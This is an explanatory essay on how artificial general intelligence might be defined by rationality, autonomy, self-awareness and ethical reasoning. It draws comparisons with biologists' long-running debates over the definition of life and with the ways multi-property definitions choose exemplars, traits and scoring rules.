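# Defining artificial general intelligence by rationality, autonomy, self-awareness and ethical reasoning

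## What AGI means and what a definition is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system whose intelligence is broad rather than confined to one kind of task. Its opposite is narrow AI, such as a chess engine that beats every human player but can do nothing else. The term has been in print since 1997, and several companies have now declared AGI a goal.

Breadth is separate from skill. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. A collection of narrow skills does not obviously amount to breadth either. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, imagined a "Kludge AI" in MIRI's *What is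 AGI?* (2013). It combines the best narrow programs and is terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. He conceded that individual people have a rather similar profile, but the Kludge AI would lack the ability to solve more or less arbitrary problems in more or less arbitrary settings, and to apply what it learns in one field to another.

Beyond that point, the definitions disagree. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort published definitions by two questions. The first is whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important part of what humans can do. Together, the answers give eight possible meanings, even without considering autonomy or ethics. Goldfeder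 and colleagues set aside a further question, whether the system must have subjective experience, because they see no test that could answer it.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checked the claim that current AI models are already AGI against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under the family that counts only task performance, but not under three others. It could not be judged under the economic family without data on how much labour the models replace. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the split is easy to see from the definitions themselves. The AGI Society, which is linked to the field's research conference and journal, notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*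 (2026) that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion to people using different definitions without saying so. In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, the philosopher Seth Lazar recommends that people "just spell it out up front." Stating a definition helps only if the audience also knows what the definition is for.

### Four jobs for a definition

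A dictionary entry reports how people use a word. A lexicographer defining "cool" has to describe accurately what speakers mean by it, and speakers who use the word differently are evidence against the entry.

A stipulation assigns a meaning to a word regardless of past usage, so it may be inconvenient but can't be proved false. For example, a swimming club may write into its rules that "junior" means a member under sixteen.

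Other definitions state what a thing is according to a theory. People identify gold as something yellow, heavy and malleable, but chemists define it as the element with 79 protons in its nucleus. That definition explains why fool's gold is not gold, however yellow it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes the chemist's method, which is to investigate the substance, from the lexicographer's, which is to investigate the word.

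A definition can also specify a test. Hitchcock (2020) gives the example of someone drafting a labour survey who needs a question that settles whether a person without paid work counts as "unemployed". Such a definition is operational because the answer to the question decides whether the person counts as unemployed for the purposes of the survey.

Proposed definitions of AGI tend to do several of these jobs at once. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) starts with a definition close to ordinary usage, that an AGI matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It then uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition to divide intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. Finally, it adapts psychological tests designed for people, so that scores can determine whether a system is an AGI.

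Each of these steps involves a decision that the finished definition may hide. Aguilera Briones argues that most definitions of AGI read as descriptions but are stipulations with unstated parameters. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that "human-level intelligence" is underspecified, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or rule for adding up abilities. A well-educated adult is a more precise standard than "a human", but whoever writes the definition still has to choose it.

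A definition can legitimately combine description with decision. In what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, one keeps the central uses of a word, stipulates the rest, and judges the result by how well it serves its purpose. *Definitions and Conceptual Analysis*, a teaching page from Skillful Reasoning, gives the related example of a philosopher comparing the moral responsibilities of the young with those of adults. Youth ends at no precise age, so the philosopher may simply choose one. But people who haven't heard of a new definition will still understand the word in the old way, as the AI researcher Andrew Ng warns in *The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence*. If a robot is called self-aware because it recognises itself in a mirror, they may think it is sentient.

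### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet to fall under a definition, and a sufficient condition is one that is enough for it to do so. Having a grandchild is necessary for being a grandmother but not sufficient, since grandfathers have grandchildren too. Being female is also necessary, and the two conditions together are sufficient. A definition that requires every property on its list, as this one does, is called conjunctive.

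Many useful words have cluster definitions, which require enough of the features on a list but no particular one. For example, sneezing, a cough, a sore throat and a blocked nose are all signs of a cold, and someone with enough of them has a cold in the everyday sense, even if one is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* notes that biology textbooks sometimes define life by a list of characteristics. A bare list doesn't specify whether something must have all the characteristics or only enough of them.

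The guess affects how many combinations of properties count as AGI. Four properties, each either present or absent, give 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles. A conjunctive reading, which requires all four, admits one profile. A cluster reading admits five if it requires at least three properties, and eleven if it requires at least two.

A definition can admit things it should exclude or exclude things it should admit. Defining a grandmother without the word "female" would include grandfathers, while adding "grey-haired" would exclude a woman of forty with a newborn grandchild. In a conjunctive definition, which requires every listed property, fixing one error can cause the other, because each added requirement can only shrink the class or leave it unchanged. An author who keeps adding properties to exclude chatbots runs a growing risk of excluding a system that everyone would want to call AGI.

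Philosophers look for such errors with counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a definition that has no actual counterexamples from one that meets the stricter standard of having no possible counterexamples. The weaker standard is little help with AGI, since there is no actual system that people agree is an AGI. People therefore argue about imagined systems. For example, they ask whether a machine that does everything one would expect of an AGI, but has no awareness of itself, would still deserve the name. Such counterexamples work only against a definition meant to fit how people use the term or the nature of AGI itself. Someone who merely stipulates a meaning can ignore them, but is then no longer telling anyone else what AGI is.

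### The four-property definition

Some accounts of AGI look past the range of tasks and ask what sort of agent the system would have to be. Put together, they yield the four-property definition:

X is AGI if and only if X is artificial and R(X) and A(X) and S(X) and E(X).

- R, rationality: X draws sound conclusions from its information and chooses actions that suit its goals.
- A, autonomy: X acts without a human directing it, or, on a more demanding reading, sets its own goals.
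- S, self-awareness: X has information about itself and uses it, or, on a more demanding reading, has experience of itself.
- E, ethical reasoning: X can work out what it ought to do and give moral reasons for it.

The "only if" makes each property necessary, so an AGI without self-awareness would refute the definition. The "if" makes the four properties together sufficient, so an artificial system that had all four but was not AGI would also refute it.

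No author appears to have published exactly this list. It combines criteria from different sources, some with stronger precedents than others. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, defines general intelligence by a minimal set of characteristics, including reasoning, and holds that whether an algorithm can reach AGI depends crucially on whether it can set its own goals. The definition adopted by the AI company OpenAI, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, also includes autonomy: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) covers self-awareness, which it explains as a system's understanding of its own properties, capabilities, limitations and role.

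Ethical reasoning has the least support. Lazar attributes to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a version of AGI covering all human cognitive functions, and his examples of those functions include moral cognition, but only as one item in a long list. Geudens (2026), in the newsletter essay *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, complains that current definitions leave out moral competence, which is some evidence that few people include it.

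The formula has no separate term for generality. A defender of the definition can include it in rationality, so that R requires sound reasoning on any subject. Otherwise the definition is too broad, because a narrow system might satisfy all four conditions. A nursing robot, for example, might do so by reasoning well about the patients on one ward, working unsupervised, keeping track of its own limits and weighing a patient's wishes against her safety.

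The four-property definition can be read as a stipulation about how to use the term "AGI" or as a claim about what general intelligence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, so we can be certain that raimexes are rational without examining one. If the definition of AGI is also a stipulation, "every AGI can reason about ethics" is certain for the same reason. That offers no reassurance about any machine, because a powerful system without ethics would not be called an AGI. As a claim about general intelligence, the definition would be more informative but would need much more support.

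### The reply to "AGI is ill-defined"

Some researchers have declined to discuss the arrival of AGI because so much about its definition is unsettled. Pat Hayes, a past president of the AI association AAAI, said the question of when human-level AI would arrive was unanswerable because he did not accept the notion as meaningful. In MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (June 2013), Muehlhauser collected this and similar answers and replied that useful work often precedes a precise definition.

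One of his examples, borrowed from the physicist Milan Ćirković, is the concept of number, which mathematicians had not properly defined in the modern sense until set theory gave them a way to do so in the twentieth century. An example closer to AGI is the self-driving car. Vague definitions of it had circulated since the 1930s, and the borderline cases included a car that followed a buried cable, a modified 1955 Studebaker that braked for obstacles but needed every turn programmed in advance, and a vehicle that drove itself for 98.2 per cent of a trip across the United States in 1995. The lack of an agreed definition does not seem to have slowed the engineers much.

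Muehlhauser limited this tolerance, because a term that carries no information is useless. He therefore gave a working definition of intelligence as optimization power (an agent's ability to achieve its goals in a wide range of environments) divided by the resources it uses. For AGI he set out four operational tests, in what he took to be rising order of difficulty: a program fools half the judges in a thirty-minute conversation, a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar house, a robot earns a university degree by attending classes, and machines can do economically important jobs. He leaned towards the employment test, which comes from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, but expected to replace it within twenty years. The history of chess supports this caution. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect, but by 2013 machines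 had beaten the best players for about fifteen years without becoming general.

The car analogy may only partly apply to AGI. Engineers had precise measures of progress, such as accident rates and the share of a journey driven unassisted, and Muehlhauser notes that AI researchers have their own. But the engineers also knew roughly what they were aiming for, because they saw human drivers every day. Aguilera Briones argues that rival definitions of AGI measure different quantities, and that further evidence about what systems can do need not bring them together. If that is right, research on AGI may not end in a precise definition, as research on number did.

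Others want the definitions sooner. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, draws the opposite lesson from the history of science in its textbook. It argues that safety research needs rigorous definitions, just as physics needed standard units such as the metre and the watt to get beyond qualitative description. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) ask for shared operational definitions so that people can compare models and assess their risks. Muehlhauser's reply still holds for people who study or build AI without a sharp definition, but not for someone who announces that AGI has arrived and cannot say what would have counted as its absence.

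Muehlhauser's working definition ties intelligence to performance that outsiders can measure, whatever produces it. He remarks that people who care whether machines are conscious already have the word "consciousness" for that. On this view, the definition of AGI should include self-awareness or ethical reasoning only if a machine cannot perform well enough without it.

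## How biologists define life

Biologists have argued about lists of properties for much longer than AI researchers have. They also have the advantage of agreed cases to test a definition against, since nobody doubts that dogs, oaks and bacteria are alive. Even so, the philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba found no broadly accepted definition when they reviewed the subject in *Defining 'Life'* (2002), and every candidate they considered seemed to face problems, often counterexamples.

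### Three models

Most people learn at school to define life by a list of traits. Living things are organised, usually into cells. They metabolise, taking in matter and energy to build and run their bodies. They keep their internal state steady (homeostasis), grow, respond to their surroundings and reproduce, and over generations they adapt. The list varies between textbooks. In *The problem of defining life* (2026), the biologist Jessica Abbott and the philosopher Erik Persson give a typical version with five traits: energy use, growth and development, reproduction, homeostasis and evolutionary adaptation.

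The biochemist Daniel Koshland looked for the principles that make such traits possible. His article "The Seven Pillars of Life", which *Science* published in 2002, names seven:

- Program: an organised plan of the organism's ingredients and how they interact, which DNA carries in life on Earth.
- Improvisation: a way of changing the program when the environment changes, which happens through mutation and selection.
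- Compartmentalisation: a boundary, such as a membrane or skin, that separates the organism from its surroundings.
- Energy: a continuing supply of it to keep the chemistry going.
- Regeneration: the replacement of worn-out parts, and a fresh start through reproduction.
- Adaptability: quick responses to events, such as pulling a hand away from a fire.
- Seclusion: some means of stopping the many reactions in one small space from interfering with each other.

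NASA's working definition of life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". "Self-sustaining" means that the system keeps going without continual outside intervention. "Darwinian evolution" means that the system makes imperfect copies of itself, that the copies pass on their imperfections, and that some variants survive and reproduce better than others. The definition doesn't include growth, homeostasis or response to the surroundings.

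### Five test cases

People usually count mules and dormant seeds as alive and flames and salt crystals as not alive, but they disagree about viruses. The table shows the result of treating each model as a strict definition, where a thing must have every item to count as alive.

| Case | Textbook list | Koshland's pillars | NASA's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Excluded: no metabolism of its own | Excluded: no energy supply of its own | Unclear: it evolves, but only with a host's help |
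| Mule | Excluded: sterile | Excluded: cannot pass on a changed program | Excluded: sterile |
| Dormant seed | Excluded while dormant | Excluded while dormant | Admitted: it can still grow and breed |
| Flame | Excluded: no homeostasis or adaptation | Excluded: no program | Excluded: no inherited variation |
| Salt crystal | Excluded: no metabolism | Excluded: no program | Excluded: no inherited variation |

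All three models classify the flame and the crystal correctly but the mule incorrectly, and the two results are connected. If metabolism were enough, a flame would count as alive. *The Definition of Life*, a University of Colorado course handout, points out that fire consumes matter, gives off waste and grows. If reproduction were enough, a crystal would count too, because salt crystals give rise to more salt crystals. The usual solution is to require heredity, which means that copies vary and pass on their variations. Powder from a ground-up sodium chlorate crystal can seed new crystals, but these don't inherit the particular flaws of the original.

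A mule cannot meet that requirement because it has no offspring. Strictly speaking, neither can a lone rabbit, which needs a partner, or a couple in their eighties. One way to count them as alive is to apply the evolutionary requirement to populations and the other requirements to individuals. Abbott and Persson show that nothing at either level then has all five properties on the textbook list. An individual can use energy, grow, reproduce and keep its internal state steady, but only a population can adapt by evolution. Cleland and Chyba similarly object to separating "life", which evolves, from "living entities", which need not. Unless there is an independent reason for the distinction, it merely protects the definition. The University of Colorado handout considers another option, which is to count anything with the genetic potential to reproduce. That might include the mule, but it would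 exclude a microbe that a laboratory had designed to be sterile.

Dormant seeds can go years with almost no metabolism or growth, so they fail any definition that requires a thing to be metabolising or growing now. A definition can require the ability instead of the activity, but an ability may not show until something triggers it. A botanist with a very old seed may have to plant it to find out whether it was alive. The word "capable" in NASA's definition raises the same problem. Cleland and Chyba ask how long a spacecraft on another planet would have to wait for a system to demonstrate that it can evolve, and under what conditions. They don't consider the objection decisive, since someone may yet devise a quicker test, but until then NASA's wording does not work as an operational definition for a space mission.

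Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive. Most introductory textbooks call them non-living because they have no metabolism and cannot reproduce outside a host cell. Biologists who count them as alive give more weight to their ability to evolve and their relatedness to other organisms. When Abbott informally asked 40 biologists at Lund University whether viruses are alive, they split almost exactly in half.

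If viruses are alive, metabolism can't be a necessary condition for life. But biologists who exclude viruses for depending on a host have to explain why *Rickettsia*, a bacterium that also lives only inside other cells, counts as alive. Learning more about viruses has not settled the question. One hypothesis is that they descend from bacteria or other parasites that gradually lost genes and independent functions. If this is right and metabolism is essential to life, those lineages evolved from living to non-living.

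The word "chemical" in NASA's definition excludes computer programs. Without it, a simulation in which programs copy themselves, vary and compete might qualify as alive. But the word also excludes any non-chemical life that someone might discover or build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel case in which someone rules out silicon-based life by stipulating that life is carbon-based. This would not persuade a researcher who found the stipulation unintuitive. Abbott and Persson also find "chemical" too broad, since almost anything could count as a chemical system. They add that the definition is too narrow because artificial cells are unlikely to have undergone Darwinian evolution. That objection is weaker, because the definition requires only that a system be capable of evolving.

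Cleland and Chyba argue that anyone who defends a definition by dismissing one of these cases as an unimportant exception is relying on a further criterion that the definition leaves out.

The choice of criterion had practical consequences in 1976, when NASA's Viking landers tested Martian soil for signs of microbial metabolism. The head of the biology team later wrote that one set of results, on its own, would almost certainly have passed as presumptive evidence of life. Most scientists rejected that reading, partly because another instrument, not designed to detect life, found no organic molecules. In effect, they gave a biochemical definition priority over a metabolic one. According to Cleland and Chyba, it now appears that this instrument would have failed to detect bacteria at about a million cells per gram of soil.

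### Cleland and Chyba's case for a theory

Cleland and Chyba do not think that a better list would end the dispute. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A definition gives the meaning of a word by analysing a concept that people already have.
2. This works fairly well for categories that depend on human interests and conventions. There is nothing more to being a bachelor than being an unmarried adult man.
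3. It does not work for natural kinds, which are categories whose membership depends on nature. Something can have all the properties by which people recognise a natural kind and still not belong to it.
4. Water is a natural kind. Before molecular theory, people could define it only by properties such as being wet, odourless, tasteless and thirst-quenching, and no analysis of that concept could have revealed that water is H₂O.
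5. If life is a natural kind, biologists who define it by its observable features are in the same position, because they have no general theory of living systems.

They conclude that biologists will keep disagreeing about which features are essential until they have such a theory. In a later book chapter, quoted in a University of Colorado article about Cleland's work, they call the scientific project of defining life fundamentally mistaken.

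Several historical cases illustrate the third premise. In the seventeenth century, people debated whether bats, which resembled birds more than rodents, were birds. Jewellers long used "jade" for both jadeite and nephrite, which chemists later found to be different minerals. Alchemists considered the ability to dissolve things a mark of water, and called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or "strong water". In each case, people used the word competently but lacked knowledge of the substance or animal.

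The last premise is conditional, and Cleland and Chyba concede that life may not be a natural kind, in which case its definition will always be a matter of linguistic choice. Biologists cannot easily find out whether it is one, because all known life has a single origin. Abbott and Persson explain that biologists may be unable to distinguish the features all life must have from those that organisms on Earth happen to share through common ancestry. Cleland and Chyba therefore hope to learn from synthetic life and life from other planets.

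The water example is also imprecise. In *Why the term 'life' is important to research in astrobiology*, Cleland (2022) describes even the purest water as composed primarily, but not exclusively, of H₂O molecules. An essay on the website Primordial Scoop concludes that chemistry explains water without giving necessary and sufficient conditions for it. If so, a future theory of life could explain organisms very well without settling whether viruses are alive.

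The same essay criticises the chemist Steven Benner, who defends what he calls a "definition-theory" of life. On this approach, NASA's phrase is more than an analysis of a word because it includes a theory about how living things arise. The essay questions why that should be called a definition. The dispute is partly about labels, but it also raises the factual question of whether Darwinian evolution explains life as molecular theory explains water. Cleland and Chyba doubt that it does. They describe a hypothesis that early cells metabolised and reproduced before they could copy genetic information exactly, and so before Darwinian evolution began. If explorers found such cells elsewhere, few people would call them lifeless.

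Abbott and Persson raise a more practical objection. If biologists need alien life to build the theory, they first have to recognise it, and for that they seem to need a definition. Cleland answers that they should look for anomalies, things that fit no existing category, and study those. Abbott and Persson are not convinced, because definitions influence which questions scientists ask and where they look. Viking partly supports their view, since even an anomaly goes unnoticed unless someone has sent an instrument that can detect it.

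### Machery's dilemma

Cleland and Chyba cite the mule as an obvious example of a living thing. That judgment relies on the everyday idea of life, which they themselves consider a poor guide to what life is. The philosopher Edouard Machery noticed this inconsistency, and in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* (2011) he finds it throughout the literature, where scientists say they want a scientific definition but reject each other's proposals by appealing to common sense. He argues that they have to choose between the everyday concept and a scientific one, and that defining life is impossible if they choose the first and pointless if they choose the second.

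The argument that defining life is impossible comes from the psychology of concepts. If people had a mental definition of life, they should classify all living things with about the same speed and reliability. In experiments on other concepts, however, people classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones. Similarly, if "murder" meant "kill intentionally" plus some further conditions, people should take longer to process "murder" than "kill", but the philosopher Jerry Fodor and his colleagues found no difference.

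Psychologists have proposed several alternatives. In one, people compare a thing with a prototype, a set of properties that most members of the category have. In another, they compare it with particular members they remember. According to Machery, none of the leading theories allows for a property that everything must have to count as alive. Discarding the judgements that don't fit a definition wouldn't settle the matter, because there would be many ways to do so, each yielding a different definition, and no good reason to prefer one.

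Machery argues that defining life is pointless because scientists have different purposes. Researchers on the origin of life want a broad definition that covers the simplest systems. Researchers in artificial life, who try to create life in computers or robots, need a strict one, or critics will say that their creations qualify too easily. Thomas Ray's Tierra, in which programs copy themselves with changes and compete for computer memory, would impress few sceptics if almost anything counted as alive. Synthetic biologists can watch whether their products evolve in the laboratory, but scientists using a Mars lander can't wait that long. Machery expects such fields to settle on different definitions, and he sees nothing to gain from asking which of them is the definition of life.

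Machery also warns that a definition won't necessarily remove borderline cases. He invents the word "flog" for anything blue and square. Although this definition is complete, it will still be unclear whether some things are flogs, because "blue" is vague. Terms used to define life, such as "self-sustaining" and "metabolism", may be just as vague.

Defenders of definitions can answer both halves of the dilemma. Their definitions needn't match every everyday judgement about life, because an explication in Carnap's sense has to keep only the clear cases. Machery accepts a similar point, arguing that a scientific definition would agree with common sense about dogs and rocks and so would not change the subject.

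Biologists already use different definitions of species for different purposes. A common one groups organisms that can mate and produce fertile offspring. It is useful for studying how populations become genetically incompatible, but not for classifying bacteria, which don't mate. Abbott and Persson accept that several definitions of life could coexist in the same way, although they think the public and policymakers would still benefit from a common one. Machery's argument is therefore a strong objection to seeking a single correct definition, but a much weaker objection to a working definition for a particular purpose.

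### Surveys of definitions

Existing definitions of life may share a common core, even if argument can't settle which one is best. In 2011 the molecular biologist Edward Trifonov analysed the vocabulary of 123 published definitions. He sorted their main terms into nine groups and kept the two he considered the necessary minimum, reproduction and variation, to get "self-reproduction with variations". Like a lexicographer's, his method shows how scientists write about life. But the resulting definition excludes mules, which are alive but almost always sterile, and would seem to include a computer program that makes imperfect copies of itself.

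In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) collected new definitions by asking researchers in biology, computer science, physics and other fields to define life in about three sentences. They received 68 usable answers from 14 countries, including 41 from the United States. When they sorted the answers by hand, only 14 of the 68 fell under replication, reproduction, evolution or heredity, the features that Trifonov took as essential. Self-organisation and other dynamics appeared in 29 per cent of the answers, and energy and thermodynamics in 26 per cent.

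Fifty-four per cent of the definitions treated life as a matter of degree. The biologist Daniel McShea, for example, wrote that earthworms are probably very alive, viruses much less so, hurricanes only a little and rocks negligibly. Some respondents doubted that a definition was worth seeking.

Bender and colleagues then had three language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) compare every pair of definitions. The models gave each pair a score *r* between −1, for opposed frameworks, and 1, for full agreement. Each model scored a pair six times, so the final figure averages 18 scores. The researchers converted it into a distance:

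d = √(2(1 − r))

Two definitions that fully agree are at distance 0, unrelated ones at about 1.41 and opposed ones at 2. A clustering program then repeatedly merged the closest definitions or groups, and the researchers stopped it before it joined clearly different ideas.

This left eight groups. The 24 definitions in the largest group describe life as a self-maintaining, goal-directed system that processes information. Another 21 describe it as a process that organises itself by using up energy. Bender and colleagues see an emerging consensus because these two groups overlap and together contain 66 per cent of the answers.

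The evidence for a consensus is weak. The researchers chose the respondents by hand and say the sample does not represent any field. Two of the 68 definitions were the researchers' own. The models' scores correlated well (between 0.73 and 0.81), but models that learned from similar texts could make the same mistakes. Taken separately, the three models produced between 7 and 11 groups of definitions, and only 53.7 per cent of pairs were together in all three groupings or apart in all three. Bender and colleagues have since taken the study to the journal *Biological Theory*.

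Many of the respondents later argued by email. *Defining Life* (Kofman, Adami and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the exchange almost verbatim and reports that experts still disagree about whether a definition is possible or useful.

### Lists that a living thing need not meet in full

Abbott and Persson conclude from the failure of strict lists that a living thing need not have every property. They draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. It is probably impossible to list features that all games share and nothing else does, but people recognise solitaire as a game because it resembles other card games. They apply this idea to life with a cluster definition, in which some criteria can matter more than others. A mule can then count as alive despite being sterile, because of everything else it shares with horses and donkeys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy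 suggests that textbook definitions of life may already work this way, as prototypes.

To try out the approach, Abbott and Persson gathered about 30 criteria from textbooks and research papers and gave each of 32 things a score of 1 or 0 on every criterion. Seventeen of the things were organisms, from a gut bacterium to humans. Eight were non-living, including snowflakes, clay crystals and memes. The other seven were doubtful cases, such as viruses, sperm and red blood cells. A clustering program then grouped the things by overall similarity.

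The organisms formed one group and the non-living things another. Viruses were in the non-living group, while sperm and red blood cells were in the organism group, next to bacteria that live inside other cells. Viruses met 12 or 13 criteria, only slightly fewer than the 14 or 15 that sperm and red blood cells met. A rule that required at least 14, which few biologists would choose for its own sake, would count a red blood cell as alive and a virus as not alive.

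The approach allows for weights, but this trial did not deliberately assign any. Evolution still counted, in effect, three times in the clustering, because the list contained "evolves", "adapt to the environment" and "natural selection" as separate criteria. Choosing how finely to divide the properties in a cluster definition can change the result as much as assigning an explicit weight.

Abbott and Persson also tested whether a statistical procedure could use the criteria to separate living from non-living things. When the doubtful cases were classed as non-living, the procedure sorted all 32 cases correctly using two criteria, feeding and homeostasis. When they were classed as living, it got only 14 right. Classing everything as living would have got 24 right, so the low score may be due as much to the method, which used many criteria on few cases, as to the nature of life. Still, the contrast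 shows how much the choice of criteria depends on first deciding whether viruses and blood cells are alive.

The most general criteria, such as order and adaptation to the environment, might apply to alien or synthetic organisms, but they were among the worst at separating known living things from non-living ones. More specific criteria, such as having enzymes, did much better but may apply only to life on Earth. Abbott and Persson call their results preliminary and want other researchers to repeat the exercise with different criteria and cases. They grant that people may disagree about how much resemblance is enough.

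### A list for deciding about robots

People sometimes want to know whether a particular thing is alive before biologists have agreed on a definition of life. In *How to Define Life*, John Loike and Robert Pollack begin with robots that can read human emotions and organisms whose DNA contains synthetic letters. They note that Saudi Arabia has given citizenship to Sophia, a humanlike robot, and propose a simple list of criteria for deciding whether synthetic organisms and robots are living beings.

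Almost any proposed definition of life will count dogs as alive and rocks as not alive, so these cases can't show which definition is right about robots. A definition's wording may also decide the dispute in advance. The word "chemical" in NASA's definition excludes a population of evolving programs, however lifelike they become, but the programs may qualify if the word is removed.

Loike and Pollack also ask whether robots that mimic biological life should have the status of persons. A definition of life cannot settle that, because bacteria are alive and nobody considers them persons.

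## How definitions of AGI are built from several properties

Anyone who defines AGI by several properties must choose an exemplar, meaning a case that everyone accepts as generally intelligent, and then decide which of its traits to use, how to combine them, and what thresholds to set. Unlike biologists, people who define AGI have only one undisputed exemplar, the human being, so they can't easily tell which human traits are part of general intelligence and which are just particular to humans.

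### Choosing the exemplar

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI systems with a well-educated adult. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, compares them on each task with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, denies that there is a single human level. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?* (2025), a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he also points out that an AI may far exceed people at one kind of cognitive work while lagging at another. His "full" AGI combines autonomy, generality and a very high level of skill. It performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, without help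 or oversight. He acknowledges that no human has this kind of intelligence, and that the closest example is a large group of leading experts pooling their abilities.

Whether a system counts as AGI depends on which properties a definition requires. A system that did every kind of desk work as well as a typical professional would be a "Competent AGI" for Morris and colleagues, but AGI only in a weak sense for Aguirre. No person meets Aguirre's full standard either. He wants labels for levels of capability that he expects to matter to society, and such labels need not fit any human, though the same result would be strange in a theory of general intelligence.

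### Extracting the traits

One of the earliest lists of properties comes from *Artificial General Intelligence*, a book that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited in 2007. The newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)* quotes the book's description of AGI systems, which must have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". They must also be able to solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learn to solve problems that they didn't know about when they were created.

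This wording is a close precedent for three parts of the four-property definition. Self-understanding corresponds to self-awareness, self-control to autonomy, and problem solving to part of rationality. The wording omits ethics and explicitly includes learning, which the four-property definition doesn't mention. In a journal article from the same year, Goertzel (2007) described an AGI more briefly, as a system that can reflect on itself and creatively learn and adapt. Both descriptions were informal, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that even one author with one exemplar in mind did not arrive at a fixed list of properties.

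People also have different reasons for putting a trait on the list. A reader's comment under *agi (disambiguation)* describes a common method of looking for abilities that humans have and current AI lacks, then choosing the most important one. A list made this way goes out of date as AI improves, and its author then has to drop any trait that AI has gained or replace it with one that AI still lacks.

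Definitions of AGI also combine several traits because some traits support each other. A system that learns continually can keep the results of long reasoning instead of repeating the work. If it can reflect on its own thinking, it can pick better strategies, and autonomy lets it find the information it needs. An engineer who wants one of these traits may therefore end up building all of them. This is a good reason to expect the traits to appear together, but a weaker reason to require each one in a definition, since a trait can help produce general intelligence without being essential to it.

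Over the last half-century, according to *agi (disambiguation)*, definitions have moved away from inner traits such as consciousness and agency and towards performance that outsiders can measure. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, resist this trend. They object that a performance target gives researchers no directions for building anything. Their exemplar is the human brain rather than the tasks people can do, and they extract six components from it:

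- Embodied sensory fusion: bringing together what several senses deliver.
- Core directives: built-in drives, such as securing an energy supply, that play the part self-preservation plays in people.
- Dynamic schemata: frameworks of knowledge that the system adjusts or replaces when new information doesn't fit.
- A multi-expert architecture: many specialised parts with dense connections between them.
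- An orchestration layer: a coordinator that makes deliberate, step-by-step reasoning possible.
- Interconnectedness: a quality that Subasioglu and Subasioglu call unmeasurable and suppose to result in consciousness.

A system's level, from 1 to 5, is the number of measurable components it has. The components are interchangeable for this purpose, so two systems at level 3 may have only one in common. The sixth component cannot be measured and does not count towards the level. Subasioglu and Subasioglu regard a level 5 system as practically equivalent to one with all six, and treat the difference as a question for philosophers. Any list that includes consciousness has the same problem, because if nobody can measure a required trait, either nobody can be certain that a system qualifies or people will judge systems without considering that trait.

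### Combining the traits

A complete list of properties still doesn't determine which systems count as AGI, because the result also depends on how the properties are combined. Suppose a panel scores a system from 0 to 1 on each property and gives it 0.9 for rationality, 0.8 for autonomy, 0.5 for self-awareness and 0.2 for ethical reasoning. The system counts as AGI if its overall score is at least 0.6. It qualifies if the overall score is the average of the four scores, which is 0.6, but not if it is the lowest score, which is 0.2.

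| Rule | Calculation | Overall score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 4 | 0.60 | AGI |
| Geometric mean | fourth root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.52 | Not AGI |
| Minimum | lowest of the four | 0.20 | Not AGI |

The mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so an extra 0.1 on any property raises the overall score by 0.025. The geometric mean rises more when a weak property improves. Raising ethical reasoning from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts the result to 0.57, while raising rationality from 0.9 to 1 lifts it only to 0.53. Under the minimum rule, only improving ethical reasoning would raise the score. The minimum rule is the numerical version of a conjunctive definition, because every property has to reach the threshold by itself. Under a cluster definition, the system qualifies if it needs any two properties at 0.6 or above, but not if it needs three.

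Changing the weights can change whether a system counts as AGI, even when the rule stays the same. If ethical reasoning counts twice in the mean, the overall score drops from 0.60 to 0.52.

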